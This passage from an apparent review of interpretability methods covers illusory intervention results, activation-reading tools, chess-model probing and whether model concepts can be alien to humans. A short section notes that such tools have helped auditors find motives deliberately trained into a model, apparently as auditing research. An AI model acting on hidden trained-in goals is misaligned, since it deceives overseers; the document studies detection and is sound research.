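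The reply is stronger on the experiments. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the lead can also mean very little. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. They had also reported illusory directions for factual recall, but they trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the one answer it was trained on.

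The conclusion someone wants to draw matters more than the disagreement over the word. Patching this direction can change the answer in both cases, but that doesn't show that this layer uses the direction to tell the names apart, because the patch also works when the layer is random.

*Hidden pathways* is a more general term, from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour during an intervention. To measure how often interventions rely on them, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", planted pathways supplied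 most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, at least when the pathways produced unusual activity in individual units. (This is the share of passes that were artifacts, not the share of artifacts that pass, and it comes from models altered to contain them.)

On the same task, rejecting any patch that pushed activations far from their usual values was worse than guessing at catching these cases, because the misleading patches tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the sound ones did. Liu and Chen did better by holding later units within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, then checking how much of the decision remained. Their method scored an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway drove individual units out of their usual range. When only the combination of activations was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and a refined version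 helped only in some cases.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to hold the real signal. Detectable illusions may therefore be rare unless someone searches intensively outside those directions, and the rate of undetectable illusions is unknown.

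Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that passes the intervention test, so nearly every direction it returns will pass, whether or not the model normally uses it. A pass is stronger evidence for a direction that a probe or sparse autoencoder fixed in advance, because that direction wasn't chosen to pass the test. Researchers can also compare its effect with that of random directions of the same length. A failed intervention isn't conclusive either. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that backup components can take over when researchers disable the one a model normally uses.

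### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to evaluate tools that read language models' activations. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

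In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the code produces 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such edits into claims that a predictor had to judge. A claim was true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also send up to five queries to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. No tool improved its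 predictions for either model studied. The tools also did not help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings.

The tools provided some relevant information. For the randomNum mistake, the NLA's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor suspect the names. But other outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The outputs usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see. The predictor needed the connection between them, but an AI judge found one in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

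The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever is out of place. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with everything else. Success at finding planted motives is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool explains ordinary behaviour.

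This is a serious negative result for reading activations, but it is only weak evidence about intervening on them. The predictor had read-only access, because editing the model would in effect have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and the main dataset left out behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after small changes of wording. An unfamiliar mechanism might well show up there, although the tools didn't help on the unfiltered data either.

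Any test of this kind needs a comparison with a predictor that isn't given the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four case studies published with NLAs, including the one with the rigged calculation tool. Opus could guess the cause in each case from only a description of the behaviour. The NLA's accounts may all be correct, but a tool that only produced plausible guesses would have passed too.

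*Pando* (2026) reports slightly better results for gradient methods. Agents given only samples of a model's behaviour predicted its decisions on new cases with 74% to 77% accuracy across three scenarios. The best gradient-based method raised accuracy to between 77% and 81%, while a circuit-tracing tool lowered it slightly in every scenario. The margins of error were about four points, so the gains are modest.

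Accurate prediction also doesn't show which mechanism a network uses when several would give the same outputs. For example, the Clock and Pizza mechanisms both predict that a network will add correctly, so researchers had to distinguish them using cases where their formulas predict different scores.

### Giving the feature to another learner

If a reported pattern carries information, a second learner should be able to use it. The relabelled photographs and the teachability filter for chess concepts both rely on this. This test works well for exposing patterns that come only from the architecture. For example, a new network can't learn to tell wolves from huskies using a grid that looks the same on both.

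This test is much worse at showing what the original model does. Carter and colleagues' retrained network learned from random pixels that did not help the original network, so those pixels contained information the original network wasn't using. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the original model's reasoning only when combined with an intervention on that model.

A second learner can also pick up the first one's shortcut. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that a constant background artifact can look robust because it produces high agreement between models. For example, if all the sick birds lived in a barn with a noisy fan, any competent learner would pick up on the fan noise. Testing the second learner on recordings from another farm would help, as long as that farm doesn't have the same problem.

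Researchers can estimate how often spurious features pass a transfer test by training a second, similar learner on equally rich material that lacks the feature, as Schut and colleagues did with random chess positions. If the second learner improves just as much as the first, the first learner's improvement is not evidence for the feature.

### Independent tools and separate training runs

Buckner proposes borrowing *triangulation* from sociology, where no survey method is fully trustworthy and there is often no known right answer to check it against. Sociologists ask the same question in as many different ways as they can and place more trust in an answer that recurs. For neural networks, this would mean training many kinds of model on the same data and checking whether the same feature appears in each.

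Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If two tools each report 90% of real features and 30% of artifacts, and their errors are independent, both will report a real feature 81% of the time and an artifact 9% of the time, so agreement multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 9. If the second tool repeats 80% of the first one's false reports, the multiplier falls to about 3.4. If the second tool always gives the same result as the first, the multiplier is 3, the same as for one tool.

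Tools that share a prior give results that are far from independent. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the activations and may entirely miss concepts arranged differently. Ten autoencoders with the same sparsity penalty could all split a circular representation of the days of the week into seven separate latents because of that penalty, so their agreement would not show that the model represents the days separately.

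High agreement rates can also be misleading when most cases are negative or when one tool was trained on the other's labels. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compared a probe with the Tuned Lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions, on questions that require two facts. The tools agreed on 86% to 92% of cases, but the probe marked only 11% to 21% of cases as positive, and most of the agreement was on negatives. Two tools that each marked a random 15% of cases as positive would agree about 75% of the time. On another task, agreement reached 93% to 96%, but the researchers had trained the probe on the other method's labels.

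Disagreement between tools is also common. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) ran several attribution tools on the same models of DNA sequences. The rank correlation between any two tools' scores was below 0.4, and some pairs were unrelated. Running only one tool would not have revealed this. The tools may be measuring different things, as the plain gradient and integrated gradients do, so their disagreement doesn't show that all but one of them are wrong.

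Repeating one tool with a different random seed is a narrower check. The close match between two small GPT-2 dictionaries doesn't hold in general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. The other 70% may still be meaningful, because unstable latents can cover the same subspace as a group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also saw this in artificial data where they knew the true features. If a strange latent vanishes on retraining, it is worth checking whether the subspace it shared with nearby latents reappears.

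Retraining the *model* is different, because two trained models can really differ. For example, AlphaZero's training runs settled on different replies to the same opening. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes more generally that different architectures may learn distinct but valid reasons for the same answers. A feature that appears in only one trained model may therefore still be what that model uses.

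Buckner also points out that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices cause which artefacts. The grids in gradient maps were an easy case because they had an obvious suspected cause, which researchers could test by changing the stride. Without a suspected cause, a researcher might compare a dozen networks that all use ReLU and never find out that ReLU caused the artefact.

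### An unresolved result in chess

Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight). In the early layers, the probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers describe this as a drift towards "alien representations".

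The probes could detect only the six human concepts, so the decline shows that something became harder to read but doesn't show what replaced it. Lomasov and colleagues report no interventions and no comparison with an untrained network. At least four explanations more ordinary than unfamiliar reasoning remain possible, and an experiment could test each.

| Reading | Experiment | Result that would support it |
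|---|---|---|
| The early layers mostly hold the input | Train the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy | They do about as well as at layer 2 |
| Deep layers store the concepts nonlinearly | Train more flexible probes on far more positions, then alter what they detect | Accuracy at layer 15 recovers, and the alterations change the model's moves |
| The model has already used the concepts | Erase a concept early, and compare positions that share a best move but not the concept | Erasure changes the moves, but the positions look alike at layer 15 |
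| The positions are too few or unrepresentative | Label thousands of new positions automatically and repeat the study | The decline shrinks or disappears |

The easiest experiment to run is the comparison with the raw input. The network receives a move along with the board, and the move's notation may partly reveal one of the six concepts, the advance of a pawn on the a, b or c file. If so, a high score at layer 2 doesn't require the network to have understood anything about chess, and the network may never have had a human-like stage to drift away from. McGrath and colleagues ran both of these controls on AlphaZero.

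Lomasov and colleagues did try a nonlinear probe, which read all 79 tokens of the input instead of one. It scored lowest, with 66.77% for central pawn play against 85.68% for the best linear method. This doesn't rule out nonlinear storage, because the probe also did worse in early layers, where the linear methods showed that the information was present. It was probably a poor probe. A powerful enough probe, however, could work out knight outposts itself from whatever information about the board remains. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. This is why the table adds an intervention.

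The concepts may also be encoded at tokens the linear probes didn't cover, since the probes were applied only to the token used to score the move. In *Chessformer* (2026), some features of another chess network were hard to interpret from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the researchers could see which square each activation belonged to.

Evidence from another chess network supports the reading that the model has already used the concepts by then. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed a version of Leela Chess Zero and found that information relevant to the decision gathers on the squares a piece will move from and to. One feature in layer 14 was on the predicted destination square in 99.2% of sampled cases, and others tracked how good the position was. A network that has to output a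 move has little need for a clear record of pawn structure near its last layer. But features for checkmate threats were still present in layer 13, so the late layers did represent some human concepts.

The decline may not be typical, either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero represented the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly in its middle to late layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) read off the moves that each layer of another chess network would favour, and found that preferences related to human concepts fluctuated in the early layers and settled in layers 6 to 10. This measures influence on moves, not readability, but it gives little reason to think that human-like reasoning is confined to the early layers.

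The decline in scores with depth is too large and consistent to be bad luck. Scores fall by 15 to 30 points across six concepts, and the decline also appears in ordinary chess, where the positions came from a separate suite of 1,500. Individual results from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, are less reliable. Lomasov and colleagues assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. If each concept had as many counterexamples, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points.

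The choice of positions is a bigger worry than their number. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the same tools to explain one scene classifier twice, with a different collection of labelled photographs each time. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. They also trained two directions in the same classifier for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. Both directions usually detected the concept well, but the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction.

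When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.60% to 72.36%, and they concluded that the model relies on memorised patterns. But a probe that had learned some peculiarity of the ordinary positions would show the same drop, whatever the model understood. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train probes on two independently chosen sets of *ordinary* positions and test each probe on the other set. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the Chess960 drop would be due to the probes.

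Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the category they are meant to explain. In their example, a tool explains the category "bathroom" using toilet, shower and bathtub, each of which was harder to detect than the bathroom. A chess model might likewise find good moves without first forming the concepts in a strategy manual, which would differ from the way people are taught. But probe accuracy is likely to fall under this explanation and under all the ordinary ones, so a fall does little to distinguish them. A better case for alien representations would start from a specific deep feature that changes the model's moves when researchers alter it, reappears with a different tool, and still makes no sense to strong players.

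## Whether some model concepts are beyond human understanding

A feature that strong chess players can't understand today might make sense to them after ten more years of work. A concept is alien only if every future attempt to translate it would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on such concepts being few or unimportant, and they call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything that matters to an intelligence's behaviour, as long as the knowledge implicit in that intelligence falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of what matters.

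Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both forms as conjectures, without arguing that they are true, and leave it to others to define the terms precisely and then prove or refute the claims. The conjectures allow people as much time as they need, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The idea resembles the physicist David Deutsch's view that some minds are universal explainers, much as a universal computer can simulate any other computer. But a person can simulate a system without understanding it. Someone with enough paper and patience could work through every multiplication in a language model and reach the right output without learning why it was right.

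"Most" is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variance explained, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders that recover most of the variance from English text, but what matters most to the output could be in the remainder.

A counting argument seems to support the view that some model concepts are beyond human understanding. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's internal states can be grouped in far more ways than there are descriptions. For example, ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸, to sort those states into two groups. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of 100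 characters, so almost none of these groupings has a description that short.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such distinctions are arbitrary and that the network doesn't use them. The network's own code and weights are a finite description of any distinction it does compute. That description is far too long for people to follow, and we can't determine by counting whether a much shorter one exists.

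### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

Alien concepts should be rare if all capable minds tend to arrive at the same ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. They suggested the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

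The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity between networks. One method takes each input, finds the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists. For n inputs and two unrelated networks, the expected fraction shared is k/(n − 1), or 1% for 1,001 inputs and k = 10. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such measures can give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of units. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A high score by chance is then more likely for deeper networks, because two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

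Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling how inputs were paired between the two networks, then repeating the whole comparison. The global trend towards convergence then largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence "remains open".

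Some of the likeness may come from architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. CKA is sensitive to network size, so the exact figures may be unreliable. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

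Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction and people might still have no adequate description of it. Agreement about which items are close together is also weak evidence of a shared concept. For example, a model might place two photographs close together because both contain snow, while a person might do so because both contain wolves.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by John Wentworth, concerns minds in general. As its critic *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises it, many kinds of cognitive system should converge on the same compact summaries of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the link between them with different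 hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ must satisfy two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. It can be measured in either of two distant regions of the gas, and the regions have nothing else in common. If Bob's variable fully explains the link between the regions, it must contain the temperature. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as the hidden variable, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from each one alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

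Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a variable of this kind doesn't always exist. The assumption of equal predictions is a bigger problem for understanding superhuman models, because such a model may predict things that people can't. The theorem also guarantees only that the information is present, not that anyone can extract it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can be practically impossible.

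### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, has suggested that greater capability can make a model easier or harder to interpret, depending on how capable it already is. Evan Hubinger describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warns that the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they can't form the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts then become clearer as models improve, until at about human level they start to become "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger thinks this final decline in interpretability might disappear if other AI systems helped the person studying the model.

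The closest thing to a test comes from vision science. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image networks with recordings from monkeys' visual neurons, and with maps of the image regions that people found useful for recognising objects. As the networks' accuracy increased, their resemblance to the monkey and human data first rose and then fell. On one set of recordings, it began to fall at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

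The result rises and then falls as expected, but it measures resemblance to primates, not interpretability. Some of the accurate networks relied on watermarks and backgrounds, which people understand once they notice them. The comparison with people also used smoothed gradients, and the best match was an adversarially trained network. Such training tends to make gradients look like the object, so the peak may partly come from the gradient method. Linsley and colleagues also raised the resemblance by training networks to use the regions people had chosen, so higher accuracy doesn't make the decline unavoidable.

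Some evidence supports the rising part of the curve. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved as computing power increased a thousandfold. However, the researchers built these models around a module of concepts, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary or superhuman models.

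Drawing the whole curve would require a measure that works equally well at every model size. Automated label scores don't qualify, since Heap and colleagues found that they barely distinguished the largest trained Pythia model from random networks. Chess would be a good test case. Researchers could train networks of every strength from beginner to superhuman, extract features from each in the same way, and test how well grandmasters learn to predict how changing a feature affects the network's moves.

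### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. They propose coining new words (*neologisms*) for machine concepts. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and people could combine it with words they already know.

To demonstrate the idea, they added new words to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma, training only the list of numbers that represents each word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma without the new word nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The second word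 greatly reduced this bias.

Those two words conveyed human concepts to the model, and only one word conveyed a model concept to humans. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Answers requested as "extremely" this word scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, while those requested as "extremely not" this word averaged 3.2. The low-scoring answers were often refusals. The word therefore captured something about Gemma's preferences, but people can understand the difference between an effusive recipe and a refusal to give one.

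In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They then put its descriptions into prompts in place of the words. On average across seven simple concepts, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

One strange synonym Gemma offered was "lack", for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a "machine-only synonym", but the label no longer fits, because anyone who reads about the experiment knows what "lack" does.

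A third experiment came closer to testing a concept defined by a machine. The researchers trained a word to make Gemma produce answers that a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma did this 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when given examples instead. This shows that a word can control a property that people might struggle to recognise. But the experiment didn't test whether people could learn to recognise which answers had the property. That would be the important step because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, people can use a name to refer to a concept without understanding it.

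### Why confirmed cases are nearly all translatable

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, a machine concept becomes a human one once somebody learns and explains it. Researchers also tend to accept a machine concept as real only once people can describe it, teach it or use it. For instance, researchers filtered chess concepts for teachability before grandmasters studied them. Most accepted concepts will therefore be ones people can understand, no matter how many others exist.

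Suppose researchers confirm 90% of the translatable concepts they come across and 1% of the untranslatable ones. If 90 of a model's 100 concepts are translatable, they will confirm about 81 of those and almost none of the other 10. If only 10 are translatable, they will confirm 9 of those and about one of the other 90. Even in the second case, where most of the model's concepts are untranslatable, about 91% of the confirmed concepts are translatable.

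Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found extraterrestrial life when the universe has so much room for it. They answer that interpretability researchers have mostly searched for human concepts. The same bias weakens one of Wentworth and Lorell's reasons for expecting convergence, that neural networks seem to contain much that people can interpret.

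Despite this bias, what remains unexplained may still be understandable to humans. Faulty tools produce much of what researchers discard, and some features that once looked meaningless turned out to have simple explanations, such as the waves used for modular addition. But these successes are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish features they failed to explain.

### Confirming a concept nobody understands

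Researchers can avoid this circularity if they can confirm a concept without understanding it. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly, changing it must have a specific effect, and attempts to describe it must remain weak or inconsistent while the structure stays stable. The effect doesn't have to be meaningful. It could be, for example, that the first and fifteenth words of a response become more likely to both contain the letter "a". They recommend using one set of data to choose the structure and the effect, then testing them on another, with random directions as controls.

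The first two criteria are sound if researchers take the precautions that interventions need. Some method artifacts would also meet the third. For example, absorption could leave a sparse autoencoder with a latent that is stable and affects the output but that people cannot describe. Finding the same structure with a tool that has a different prior would help rule this out. Even then, meeting all three criteria could show only that a concept is real and that nobody has explained it yet.

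In 2026, AI systems found mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that a theorem was true before they understood its proof.

They still had to understand the theorem's *statement*. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that society still needs people who can notice when a formalization "has smuggled in the wrong question". Similarly, researchers can test a clear prediction about an opaque concept, such as that strengthening it makes a chess program win more often, but they may miss effects they didn't think to measure. A proof in Lean also consists of steps that people can read, so a proof that nobody has yet understood isn't evidence of an alien concept.

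To estimate how common alien concepts might be, researchers could list the features that pass the intervention tests, before anyone tries to interpret them. They would publish the whole list, let other groups work on it for several years, and count how many features remained unexplained. They could also show people thousands of examples of each feature with feedback, since people may learn to recognise a pattern they can't put into words. Features that people still couldn't understand after both approaches would not be proven alien, but their number would put a rough upper limit on the alien share of the list.
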